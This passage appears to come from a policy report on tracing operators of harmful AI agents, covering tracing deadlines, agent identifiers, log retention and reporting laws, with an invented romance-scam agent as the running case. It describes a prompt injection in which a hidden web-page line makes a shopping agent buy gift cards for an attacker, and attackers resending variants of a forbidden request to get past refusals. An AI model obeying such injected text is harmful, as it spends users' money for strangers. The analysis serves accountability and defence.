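Preserving the logs is not enough to deter the most impatient operator. By day 90, the expected cost to him is about $19,000, well below the gain. If a court then needed another 246 days, the threat would have almost no effect on him, even if investigators had identified him on the first day. A vendor or bank might still influence him by acting within days, if losing the account or the money would hurt him enough.

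All these calculations assume that a penalty loses the same share of its weight each month. Loughran, Paternoster and Weiss (2012), in *Hyperbolic Time Discounting, Offender Time Preferences and Deterrence*, asked 478 students about a hypothetical chance to drive drunk, with gains and losses delayed by up to ten years. Their answers fitted hyperbolic discounting, in which a penalty's weight falls steeply at first and then levels off. For example, a penalty might keep half its weight after one month, a third after two and a thirteenth after twelve. Cutting a delay from one month to one day would then matter much more than cutting it from twelve months to eleven.

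Loughran and colleagues found that delay had a smaller effect for costs than for gains, and the Arizona students Nagin and Pogarsky surveyed did not respond to delay at all. Discounting is therefore a weak basis for setting a precise deadline, but a designer can at least check that the chosen limit would deter an impatient operator.

### Why a quick start raises the chance of success

The best evidence that a faster response makes offenders more likely to be caught comes from police response times in Manchester. Criminologists had long doubted that a fast response helps, largely because a 1970s study in Kansas City found no link between officers' travel time and arrests. They reasoned that victims usually call so late that a few minutes of travel make no difference.

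Blanes i Vidal and Kirchmaier (2018) tested this in *The Effect of Police Response Time on Crime Clearance Rates*, using 306,606 crimes reported to Greater Manchester Police by emergency call between 2008 and 2014. Police hurry to some kinds of crime more than others, so a simple comparison of fast and slow responses would be misleading. They therefore used the borders between the force's 11 divisions. Each division answers its own calls, and its officers often set out from the division's station. Two homes a street apart can therefore be in different divisions and at very different distances from the officers who will come.

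They divided the city into cells of about 556 by 332 metres and compared crimes in the same cell and year. Within a cell, households and types of crime did not differ systematically with distance from the station. Distance to stations without response teams had no effect on whether police solved a crime, which suggests that distance mattered because it affected how fast officers arrived.

A 10% longer response time made police 4.7 percentage points less likely to clear a crime, which usually meant charging someone. The average clearance rate was 38%. When police did clear a crime, a 10% longer response time also meant they took about 9% longer to do it.

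The simple comparison gives only about half a percentage point for the same delay. Blanes i Vidal and Kirchmaier offer two explanations for the gap. One is that police may respond faster to crimes by strangers, which are hard to solve, than to crimes whose victims know the offender. The other is that greater distance mainly prevents very fast responses, of under seven minutes, which probably go to the cases where speed helps most. The larger figure may therefore overstate the benefit of speed for an average crime.

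Part of the benefit seems to come from witnesses. When police responded 10% more slowly, a victim or witness was 1.4 percentage points less likely to name a suspect, and police were two points less likely to make an arrest within 15 minutes of arriving. The effect on naming suspects appeared for thefts but not for violent crimes, probably because victims of violence often know their attacker. A victim of "Daniel" is like someone robbed by a stranger. She cannot name the operator, so she depends on what investigators can secure quickly.

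The Manchester study is evidence about catching offenders rather than deterring them. Among neighbouring areas, those farther from a police station did not have detectably more crimes, so offenders apparently did not exploit slower police response. The comparison with AI agents is also loose, because police in Manchester gained from arriving within minutes, while a vendor's log can stay intact for weeks.

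German police have figures on a kind of evidence that disappears more like a vendor's log does. Internet providers lend each customer an IP address, a number that identifies a connection, and later give it to someone else. Only the provider's log shows who had the address at a given time. In *Erforderliche Speicherfristen für IP-Adressen* (2023), the federal police force, the BKA, examined about 66,000 reports of suspected child abuse images it had received through an American clearing house. It calculated how many addresses would have been recent enough to trace if every provider had kept its logs for a given time.

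| Days that providers keep logs | Share of reports that arrive in time |
|---|---|
| 3 | 32% |
| 7 | 76% |
| 14 | 85% |
| 26 | 90% |

Faster reporting would have the same effect as longer storage. If providers kept logs for three days and every report arrived four days sooner, police could trace 76% of the addresses instead of 32%. Keeping logs for 26 days instead of 14 would add only about six percentage points. These percentages are slightly too high, because a log does not identify someone who used public wifi or a service that hides the address.

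In a separate sample of 1,000 reports, the address led to a connection in 41% of cases, and providers had already deleted the data for about 34% of addresses. The German government has since proposed that providers keep these records for three months (Nicolas, 2026, *Bundesregierung*). The BKA's president expects such a rule to raise the share of leads that identify a suspect from 75% to 95% (heise online, *Sexual abuse*).

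The BKA warns that its curve does not apply to cases in which investigators need time to discover the address, such as cybercrime cases. Tracing an agent is usually such a case, since someone must first work out which vendor and session were involved. The curve for agents probably rises later and more slowly, so a designer should measure it on past incidents instead of using the German one.

### Harm while the trace continues

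The harm that an agent does before anyone stops it is easier to calculate:

harm = strikes per day × loss per strike × days until the stop.

Suppose "Daniel" took $8,000 from one new victim every day, beginning with the retired teacher on 3 March. By the time the vendor closed the account on 15 March, he had taken $96,000 from 12 people. If the vendor had waited until investigators identified the man on 2 June, "Daniel" would have taken $728,000 from 91 people. Even if the trace had been instant after the teacher's report on 10 March, seven people would already have lost a total of $56,000, so a quicker way to report fraud could save as much as a quicker trace.

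The formula also gives a deadline once a designer decides how much loss is tolerable. If the limit is $40,000, someone must stop this agent within five days of its first strike. An agent that took $8,000 a hundred times a day would reach the limit in 72 minutes. No police inquiry works that fast, so the vendor or the payment service would have to stop it automatically.

Stopping an agent late also weakens the threat of a penalty, because the operator's gain *B* keeps growing. An agent earning $5,000 a day would make $150,000 in 30 days, which equals the expected cost of a 30% chance of a $500,000 penalty. Unless the penalty grows with the number of victims, an operator who expects a slow response has a reason to let the agent run.

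### What other operators believe

For people considering running a similar agent, the delay lasts until the outcome becomes public, which may be long after the vendor has closed an account. If police identify a scammer in a day but keep the case secret until trial, everyone else's *p* doesn't change before then.

The German detectives' union, BDK, describes the opposite effect in *Kommt die IP-Adressen-Vorratsdatenspeicherung endlich?* (2026). It says leads often become solid only after several weeks, when the connection data may be gone, and offenders can count on staying anonymous. The union was arguing for longer data storage and gives no data on what offenders believe. Still, a scheme could plausibly gain followers while its first users go unpunished, especially if they share their methods online.

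Publicity can start before a conviction. A vendor could announce, without naming anyone, that it has closed accounts used for a particular scam. The announcement should reach people before they copy the scam, but there is no good evidence on how soon that is.

### Choosing the deadline

A designer can choose a time limit by listing the events that would make a response less useful, putting a date on each, and using the earliest date as the limit. For agents, the main events are the next strike, the movement of stolen money, a change of identity and the deletion of logs. The dates below are invented for the teacher's case, with "Daniel" again striking once a day.

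| Event | Date | What someone must do before then |
|---|---|---|
| The agent strikes again | 4 March | Stop the session or close the account |
| The teacher's money leaves the receiving bank | 5 March | Freeze the bank account |
| The operator abandons his phone number and email address | 24 March | Secure the records that lead to him |
| The vendor deletes the log | 2 April | Copy the log |

The time limit is 24 hours because tracing must finish before the next strike. The teacher did not report until 10 March, too late to prevent the 4 March strike or recover her money. But another strike was due the next morning, with another payment to follow, so police and the vendor still had less than a day to protect the next victim.

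The vendor can stop the agent without knowing the man's name. It needs only the session or the account, and the bank needs only the account that received the money. A limit of hours is therefore reasonable for these steps, although it may be hard to meet when nobody knows which vendor is involved. If finding the vendor takes longer than the agent takes to strike again, a dating app can close the profile or a bank can block payments in the meantime.

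Naming the man can take weeks, and the evidence has to last until then. In this case, the deadline is 24 March, when the operator changes phone number, because the log is deleted later. If the vendor needs five days to answer a request, police must send it by 19 March, which gives them nine days from the teacher's report to find the right session. Each known delay shortens the time available for tracing, so investigators have less than the 30 days for which the log is kept.

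A preservation request can postpone the log's deletion. In Germany, committee recommendations before the Bundesrat (2026), the chamber that represents the state governments, discuss orders requiring providers to save traffic data before the conditions for handing it over are met. A similar arrangement with a vendor would let police save the log first and deal with the legal request afterwards. The deadline would then apply to the preservation request instead of the whole trace. But someone must still know which records to save, and *Erforderliche Speicherfristen für IP-Adressen* points out that a freeze cannot identify an unknown suspect if the provider has already deleted the data.

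Once the evidence is safe, the time limit for naming the operator depends on how far ahead he looks and how soon others need to hear of the case. In the hypothetical fraud, a penalty more than 48 days away no longer deters the most impatient operator, which again suggests a limit of weeks. Both the identification and the penalty have to fall within that limit.

Rushing to name a person is riskier than rushing to suspend an account, because a vendor that suspends the wrong account can restore it the same day. If police had named the first person the payment trail led to, they would have accused the man's cousin. Too strict a target for naming people could encourage investigators to stop at the account holder and leave the real operator free.

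Average tracing time is a poor measure of whether a system meets its limits, because a few very slow traces can distort it. In Manchester the mean response time was 73 minutes but the median was 17, because a few responses took extremely long. Likewise, if nine traces take five days each and a tenth takes 300, the average is 34.5 days. If logs are kept for 30 days, that average suggests failure, although nine of the ten traces finished in time. It would be better to set targets for the share of agents the vendor must stop before the next strike and the share of operators investigators must identify before the evidence is gone.

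## Giving agents identifiers that lead to an operator

In the dating-app case, police needed four days after the teacher's report to work out which vendor and which session had produced the messages. An agent identifier, a verifiable label that ties one running agent to its operator, could reduce that step to a lookup. If every message from "Daniel" had carried one, police could have contacted the right vendor on 10 March. Investigators spent the next 80 days finding the man behind the account. The identifier alone would not have shortened that search, because its length depends on how well the issuer knows the operator.

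### Following one purchase

Suppose Amara, who runs a catering business, tells a shopping agent to buy 40 folding chairs for no more than $600. The agent finds a shop and leaves the payment to a separate payment agent.

The vendor issues an identifier when Amara starts the task. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) suggest a format with one part for the system and one for the instance, such as *shopper4:7f3a*. An instance is roughly one chat session, with its own user and history. If Amara opens another session, the part after the colon changes.

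The vendor then records which account the instance belongs to and, if it has checked her documents, that the account is really Amara's. It also gives the agent a token, a signed digital permit that other computers can check. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, recommends that the token name both the person who gave the authority and the agent using it. At present agents often act through the user's login, in which case the shop's records would show Amara buying chairs, with no sign that software did it.

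When the shopping agent contacts the shop, it signs its request with a secret number called a private key. The vendor publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check a signature but not to make one. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how this works in Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard. Each request includes the signature, a list of what it covers, its expiry time, and the web address of the public key.

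The shop's server fetches the key from that address, checks the signature and keeps a copy of the key for later visits. The signature may be valid or invalid, or the server may be unable to tell, for example because the address does not respond. The draft standard requires the signature to cover little more than the shop's web address, so someone who intercepted the request could reuse the signature for a different order at the same shop until it expired. For a purchase, the agent should also sign the contents of the order.

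The shopping agent now hands over to the payment agent, which another company may run. It should pass on less authority than it has, such as permission to pay this shop once, up to $600, before six o'clock. It can ask the server that issued its token for a narrower one, which keeps control in one place but takes time. Some newer tokens can be restricted by their holder without contacting the issuer, which is faster but makes them harder to cancel. Google's Agent Payments Protocol adds signed evidence of what Amara wanted, with one record of her instruction and another of the specific purchase. She can approve the purchase herself or let the agent approve it if it meets her conditions exactly.

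The payment agent's identifier should also link back to the shopping agent's. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical scam in which one agent creates many sub-agents, possibly at different vendors, to make fraudulent phone calls. The telephone company records each call with the caller's identifier. When victims complain, investigators follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that investigators might also trace the calls through internet addresses, so identifiers would mainly save time. But the time saved can determine whether the investigation succeeds if a log is about to be deleted. The links are easy to break, however, because a user can copy instructions by hand from one session into another.

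Permission ends when the token expires or someone revokes it. South considers revocation largely unsolved. If Amara withdraws the shopping agent's authority, the cancellation may not reach tokens the agent has already passed on. Web Bot Auth has no revocation. A vendor can remove a stolen key from its published list, but shops may go on accepting the key until they refresh their copies. With the storage period in the draft's example, that could take 24 hours, the full time limit for stopping "Daniel".

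Limiting the number of times a token can be used can reduce losses. If a hijacked payment agent can make one $600 purchase a minute, Amara could lose $36,000 with a token that lasts an hour, but only $600 with a token that allows one purchase.

Suppose the payment agent buys $600 of gift cards instead of chairs. The shop has a record of both agents and of the person who authorised them, so investigators can reach Amara quickly. They can also see from her signed instruction that she asked for chairs, so the scheme protects honest operators as well as exposing dishonest ones.

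### What the main proposals identify

Amara's purchase combines several proposals that identify different things. Chan and colleagues label the agent instance and let the vendor attach information such as a description of the system and a record of past incidents. South's token identifies both a person and an agent. It works well inside one company, where every service relies on the same login system, but less well when an agent moves between organisations. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) builds such tokens on OpenID Connect and OAuth, existing protocols for logging in and granting access.

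Web Bot Auth identifies only the service that sends a request. If thousands of people use the same shopping agent, all their requests can carry the same web address. Meunier and Major state that a valid signature doesn't show who operates an agent or whether it is harmless, and that nothing stops an agent from abandoning its address and setting up another. *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), a post by Cloudflare, a company that protects and delivers websites, describes the same difficulty: servers can identify the intermediary but not the user. A new code called a Hashed User ID partly solves this. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the code lets a site act on one account behind a shared agent, so the site can block a single customer and still serve the rest.

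Decentralised identifiers have no central issuer. An agent's owner creates one from a public key, and whoever holds the matching private key controls it. A shared registry, generally a blockchain, stores the public details. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a central registrar suits agents poorly, because agents can multiply and disappear at machine speed across platforms that do not trust each other. But the identifier alone proves only that the same key holder has returned, so the paper adds a signed delegation that binds the agent's actions to a human.

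| Proposal | What it identifies | Who vouches for it | Does it lead to the operator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | One running agent | Usually the vendor | Yes, if the vendor links it to a verified account |
| South | A person and the agent acting for them | A login server | Yes, if the server has verified the person |
| Web Bot Auth | The service sending the request | The owner of a web address | Only as far as the service |
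| Decentralised identifiers | The holder of a key | Nobody, unless someone adds a credential | Only with a delegation from a verified person |

None of these is a finished system. *AI Identity* (2026), an evaluation of current standards, finds that the Model Context Protocol, a popular way of connecting agents to tools, leaves identity out by design. It also finds that the OpenID Foundation's method of asking a person, on another device, to approve an agent's action cannot keep up with agents that act on their own.

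### Thin identity

The table's last column, which covers links to a human, matters most for deterring operators. Arbel and colleagues call such a link "thin identity" and compare it to the "know your customer" rules that make banks link transactions to identifiable people.

A story set in 2030 illustrates the problem. A man lets an AI assistant improve his home internet connection, and it starts seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from several other companies. Three months later the FBI visits because his network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist. The agent that authorised the connection gave its name as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)", and nobody claims it. A self-reported name is useless here because any other agent could report the same one.

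Arbel and colleagues also want "thick" identity, which would separate AI agents from one another as lasting actors with their own goals, so that the law could punish the agents themselves. Deterring an operator doesn't require it, but their solution covers both kinds of identity. They propose a new kind of company that AI agents would run and identifiable humans would own. The company would need a digital certificate for everything it did, and a contract or transfer without one would have no legal effect.

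That is a strong incentive for businesses, which need their contracts to be enforceable. It would do little to stop "Daniel", who only needs the teacher's $8,000 to arrive, whether or not a court would recognise the transfer.

### Labelling models, agents and people

A label for each model would be simpler than one for each running agent, and it would help when a whole model has a fault. But it would lead to the company behind the model, which may have millions of customers, rather than to the operator. Chan and colleagues prefer to identify each instance because two copies of the same model can behave differently, depending on what their users told them or whether someone hijacked them. They compare an identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which leads to the history of one particular plane as well as facts about its type. A model label would also have changed each time the operator of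 "MJ Rathbun" switched his agent between models, although the operator stayed the same.

Even a perfect label for every agent would not identify the people who operate them. In early 2026 the security firm Wiz found that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had 1.5 million agent accounts but only about 17,000 human operators. That is an average of 88 accounts each, so closing one would leave the average operator with 87. The ratio is similar inside companies, where software identities outnumber human ones by more than 80 to 1, according to *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026).

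If a penalty applies only to an identifier, the operator loses no more than the cost of a replacement, which may be too little to deter him. Ramil and colleagues assume in their security analysis that attackers can register valid identifiers at negligible cost. The penalty therefore has to apply to the operator's other agents as well, which requires an issuer that knows they are all his.

### Duties, standards and adoption in late 2026

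A consensus from an international AI safety meeting in Singapore in May 2026 lists traceable identity as one of ten principles for managing agents. Under this principle, people should be able to establish which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what permission. Model developers should supply verifiable information about a model's origin and abilities, and announce important changes to it. Agent developers should build the systems that issue credentials, and make sure agents carry proof of who authorised them. Those who deploy agents should decide which credentials each agent needs, and renew them when the agent or its model changes.

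This division is sensible for companies that want to be accountable. But the last duty falls on the operator, who is the offender in the cases that most need deterrence, so someone else would have to enforce it.

Governments and standards bodies have not settled how AI agents should be identified. In the United States, NIST launched an initiative on standards for AI agents in 2026, and its cybersecurity centre began a project on agent identity. Web Bot Auth is still a working draft at the IETF, the body that publishes internet standards, and Rijo reports that a coalition with unnamed members is also taking the wider question of agent identity to the IETF. The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, but this may not tell them which system it is or who runs it.

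Singapore's government framework for agents recommends identity management that tracks each agent and establishes who is accountable for it. China is moving towards central registration. A 2026 guide from its internet regulator calls for a platform where people can look up an agent's developer, abilities and compliance certificates, and a national committee is drafting standards for agent identity codes.

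Some companies have started identifying agents without waiting for a standard. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs all its outgoing web requests, and Google, Microsoft and Alibaba offer identity services for agents. In August 2026, Cloudflare announced wallets and optional identity for agents (Manic, 2026, *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*).

Adoption is still low. Most of the 30 prominent agents surveyed in the 2025 AI Agent Index did not disclose by default that they were AI, though doing so is a much smaller step than naming an operator. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining Web Bot Auth* that machines make 57.4% of web requests, but Meunier and Major note that most requests carry no signature.

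Voluntary schemes can spread if opting out becomes inconvenient. Chan and colleagues note that HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, became normal without a central enforcer, partly because browsers began warning people about sites that lacked it. Arbel and colleagues doubt that voluntary adoption will be enough for agents. Unlike a shop that gains customers by encrypting its site, a scammer gains nothing by making himself traceable.

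### Offenders who omit or steal identifiers

A scammer can leave the identifier out or use someone else's. In the invented example from earlier, investigators found the right session in 60% of reported cases, and 10% of harmful acts brought a penalty. If every agent carried a genuine identifier and investigators always found the session, 17% of harmful acts would bring a penalty. If only one offender in ten used a genuine identifier, the share would be about 11%.

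Better checks on operators would add about as much as the identifiers themselves. If every agent carried an identifier and the checks raised the chance of tracing an account to its real operator from 50% to 80%, 27% of harmful acts would lead to a penalty.

Supporters reply that services can refuse agents without identifiers. This should work where software uses a separate interface from people. A telephone company that lets programs place calls can require an identifier before connecting each call, and a bank can do the same for automated payments. Chan and colleagues would begin with large financial transactions and services for contacting people, because agents can do the most harm there.

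Identifiers work less well on a dating app. An agent calling itself "Daniel" can open the app in a browser and type like anyone else. South considers it nearly impossible to distinguish such an agent's actions from its user's, and a missing signature doesn't reveal the agent, since humans don't sign their requests either. To refuse unidentified agents, the app would have to ask everyone for identification, including people who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

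A service can instead slow down accounts that have no identifier. If the app let them write to only ten new people a day, an agent with 300 targets would need 30 days to reach them all. That would give victims time to report it and the app time to act. The limit would reduce the harm and make the scam less profitable even if nobody identified the operator.

A stolen identifier is more dangerous than a missing one because it leads investigators to the wrong person. Chan and colleagues warn that people who depend too much on identifiers could accuse innocent users who lack the expertise to defend themselves. They conclude that an identifier should not be the only evidence in an investigation. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that attackers could use identifiers to find and target particular agents and their users.

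Short-lived tokens make a stolen identifier less useful, and Google's cloud service ties an agent's credentials to the environment in which it runs, so a thief can't reuse them elsewhere. These measures don't stop an operator from lending out his own identity. He may hesitate to risk a good record, but only if services keep such records and act on them. Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) describes one attempt to do this, in which the company now continuously checks whether bots it has verified respect websites' preferences, because identity does not guarantee good behaviour.

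### Who should see the operator's name

Putting a name that anyone could read in the identifier would make tracing fastest. It might also deter more, if people fear that friends and employers will find out what their agents have done. But it would also expose every honest user. An agent that books medical appointments, compares loans and reads the news leaves a detailed picture of one person's life, and sites that recognised its identifier could combine their records, as advertisers do with cookies. Chan and colleagues point out that times and activities can reveal a user even if the identifier contains no name. They also worry that services might use this information to rank people and unfairly deny some of them access.

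The usual answer is a form of escrow, in which the site sees a code, the issuer keeps the operator's name, and the authorities can obtain the name through a lawful request. A car's number plate works similarly, since a witness can write it down without learning who owns the car.

Escrow delays naming the operator. If the issuer takes five days to answer a request, as in the earlier example, the trace takes five days longer than it would with a public name. This is a modest drawback, because the site can block the code and the vendor can suspend the account in the meantime.

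The more serious weakness is the database that links codes to people. Hackers could steal it, and Chan and colleagues warn that an overreaching government could force companies to reveal who uses particular systems. Only independent courts can restrict lawful requests. Issuers could limit the damage by deleting names once an investigation is unlikely to need them, and by giving each site a different code for the same agent. But then only the issuer could tell that a bank and a dating app were dealing with the same agent.

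Cryptography may eventually reduce the need for such databases. An agent could prove, for example, that it has permission to see a medical record without revealing its own identity. South sees promise in these proofs but considers them hard to combine with existing standards and regulations. Punishing someone would also still require escrow, because an investigator has to learn who the operator is.

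The case for escrow is therefore strongest for agents that can move large sums or contact many strangers, and much weaker for agents that only read web pages. If a woman uses such an agent to look for a place in a refuge, the harm to her from a leaked name would outweigh the public benefit of being able to trace her.

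## Keeping logs that make a trace possible

An identifier helps investigators only if someone records it next to what the agent did. With only *shopper4:7f3a*, they can find an account but can't tell what the agent bought, wrote or broke into. A useful log lets an outsider, even one who distrusts everyone involved, work out what happened and who started it.

### What a record needs to hold

Suppose again that Amara's payment agent bought $600 of gift cards instead of 40 folding chairs. This is an invented record of the purchase.

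| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | pay2:91c4 | Which running agent acted? |
| Account | 55-2081, Amara's catering business | Whose account was it using? |
| Time | 6 May, 14:07:32 UTC | When did it act, and what came first? |
| Input | "Order: gift cards, $600, codes to the address below" | What had the agent received? |
| Output | A request to buy the cards | What did the model produce? |
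| Tool call | Purchase sent, shop accepted | What happened as a result? |
| Hand-off | From shopper4:7f3a | Where did the task come from? |
| Authority | One payment to this shop, up to $600, before 18:00 | Was the agent allowed to do it? |

The payment agent followed its order and stayed within its permission, so investigators go back to the record of the shopping agent, which passed the order on. The shopping agent's logged input includes the text of a web page with a line, invisible to human visitors, instructing agents to buy gift cards and send the codes to an email address. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes this technique, called prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that an AI assistant will read. Investigators now need to find whoever wrote the hidden line. Without the inputs, the log would have shown only Amara's agents spending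 her money within her limits, and suspicion would have fallen on her.

Logs need separate fields for the model's output and the tool call because the two can differ. A bank may block a payment that the model requested, or a software fault may turn a $60 order into a $600 one.

### Clocks and tampering

Investigators usually start with a time, such as when a message arrived, and look for the model call that matches it. Suppose a vendor handles 10,000 calls a second. About 20,000 calls will match if the time is accurate to within a second either way, compared with 1.2 million if it is accurate only to within a minute. Everyone who keeps logs should regularly check their clocks against a shared time source. Investigators can correct for a wrong clock afterwards if someone recorded the error.

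People may also want to edit a log once it becomes evidence. A common safeguard uses hashes, which are short codes computed from a text that change if even one character does. Each new entry includes the hash of the previous one, so someone who alters the gift-card entry has to recompute the hashes in every entry after it. A person who controls the whole log can do that. The log keeper should therefore send the latest hash to an outsider, perhaps once an hour, so that any later change to older entries produces a mismatch with the outsider's copy. The chain makes tampering evident, but it can't show that an entry was true when it was written or that the agent's software logged everything.

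### Who holds which part

Normally, no single party has the whole record. The vendor has the account and the text of each call to the model, but it learns the result of a tool call only if the operator's software sends it back to the model. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, for example, the company does not run the browser actions of agents that use its Claude models, and the customer's systems store the screenshots and files from Anthropic's computer-use tool. The operator has the instructions, the tool results and perhaps the hand-offs. The shop, bank or dating app has the requests, network addresses and payments, and the victim has the messages.

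Amazon may be a fifth holder. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock, any retained data stays with Amazon, so a request to Anthropic would go to the wrong company.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, warn that failures can arise between agents in ways that no single organisation's controls can reach. A single organisation's logs cannot fully cover these failures either. If each agent passed on a shared task number at every hand-off, and each service recorded it, investigators could join the separate logs without guessing from times and amounts.

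### What EU law requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act includes logging duties for "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, but these duties do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Article 12*, on record-keeping, requires such systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. It lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must cover the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, it requires logs of events relevant to finding risks and monitoring the system, which may not include accounts or hand-offs.

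Providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, must keep logs for at least six months, according to activeMind.legal's copy of *Article 19*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers (roughly, operators). Both duties cover only logs under the company's control, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period.

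These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them, as the law firm Cooley explains. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, also exempts most systems already on the market by those dates unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030.

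Even after 2027, the logging duties will not apply to many agents that harm people, because an agent that shops or writes love letters is not normally classed as high-risk. The man behind "Daniel" would also be unlikely to keep a log even if he had a duty to.

### What vendors keep under their own terms

For now, how long a log lasts depends mainly on vendors' terms, which typically set a limit of 30 days. The table combines terms from OpenAI, two Anthropic documents (*API and data retention* and *How long do you store my organization's data?*), and a Microsoft employee's answer in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* (Singh, 2025). Microsoft may have changed its terms since.

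| Arrangement | What the vendor keeps | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | Abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI, zero data retention | No customer content in those logs, with exceptions | Not stored |
| Singh, on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI | Prompts and responses, or none with special approval | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic, standard | Inputs and outputs | Deleted within 30 days |
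| Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 onwards | Inputs and outputs | 30 days, required |
| Anthropic, older zero-retention agreements | No prompts or responses, with exceptions | Not stored |
| Anthropic, sessions flagged by its safety systems | Inputs and outputs | Up to 2 years |

Most of these periods are maximums. A company that keeps logs for "up to 30 days" may delete them sooner, so police who send a request on day 20 cannot be sure that anything is left. Anthropic's rule for its newest models instead sets a minimum. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that Anthropic introduced the rule in June 2026 because some attacks show up only across many requests. For instance, an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work.

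The two-year exception helps least when a trace depends on the victim. A vendor whose safety system recognises a scam can keep the session, and may already have closed the account. But if "Daniel" looks like a novelist drafting letters, the system doesn't flag the session and the vendor deletes it on schedule.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both looked for ways to detect misuse without keeping business customers' data themselves. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions and sends OpenAI only a narrow safety signal. OpenAI planned to start introducing it in September 2026. The company still keeps images flagged as suspected child abuse material. A safety signal might prompt a vendor to suspend an account, but it would not give investigators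 the text they need to match a victim's messages to a session.

The Stack reports that under Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, under their own retention policies. Anthropic's systems can still scan the data for misuse. Anthropic planned to introduce the scheme in phases from autumn 2026.

A scammer with a false name is unlikely to get either vendor's approval for zero retention. But a thief who steals a hospital's access key may also get the hospital's privacy terms. The vendor would know which account the thief used, but the text of his exchange with the model might be deleted as soon as the model had answered. Anthropic states that it keeps the results of its safety classifiers even under zero-retention agreements, so investigators might at least learn that something looked wrong.

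### Deadlines for reporting are not deadlines for tracing

Several laws set time limits for reporting AI incidents, but a company can meet all of them without finding out who was responsible. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to a national regulator within 15 days of the provider or deployer becoming aware of them. The limit is ten days if someone died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

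Sources disagree about when this duty starts. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026, while *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the postponed dates of December 2027 and August 2028. The Omnibus did not list Article 73 among the postponed provisions, but it postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Without those rules, the duty has little to apply to, so the bank's dates are more convincing.

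California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has happened. Both laws concern rare and very serious events, so a romance scam would not count.

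All these periods start when a company learns of the incident, and the reports go to an authority rather than the victim. Suppose an agent breaks into a system on 1 March, the vendor deletes that day's log on 31 March, and the company responsible for reporting learns of the break-in on 20 April. A report on 5 May would meet a 15-day limit, but the log would have been deleted 20 days before the company learned of the break-in.

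Under Article 73, a provider may not alter the AI system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes of an incident until it has told the authorities. This protects the system itself as evidence, but it does not oblige a separate model vendor to keep its logs.

### How many incidents come to light too late

The best figures on how long harm goes unnoticed concern break-ins to company networks. Mandiant, a Google business that investigates them, reported in *M-Trends 2025* that the median time from entry to discovery was 11 days in its 2024 investigations. Half of the break-ins went unnoticed for longer, but the median doesn't show how much longer.

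Two invented patterns of discovery give a range. In the first, half of the remaining intrusions are discovered every 11 days. In the second, discovery slows over time, with half of the intrusions still hidden after 11 days, a third after 22 and a quarter after 33. Investigators also need time after discovery. In the dating-app case, they took four days to find the session, and the earlier example allowed five more for the vendor to answer a request. If a log is kept for 30 days, subtracting those nine leaves 21 days for someone to notice the intrusion.

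| Logs kept for | Time left for discovery | Too late, first pattern | Too late, second pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 21 days | 27% | 34% |
| Six months | 174 days | almost none | 6% |

Roughly three in ten intrusions would be discovered too late with 30 days of logs, compared with at most about one in 17 with six months. Delays are longer when an outsider tells the victim about the intrusion. Mandiant's median for those cases was 26 days, excluding cases in which the attackers announced themselves, so more than half would miss the 21-day window however the detection times are distributed.

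"Too late" here means that the first day's log has been deleted. Investigators could still trace some of these cases, because an intruder who is still active leaves newer records. But Mandiant's clients can afford specialist investigators, and smaller organisations may take longer to notice an intrusion. Fraud victims follow a different timetable. The teacher reported "Daniel" after a week, but someone who still believes in the romance may not report it for months. A vendor should therefore replace the 11 days with figures from its own incidents.

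### The cost of keeping more

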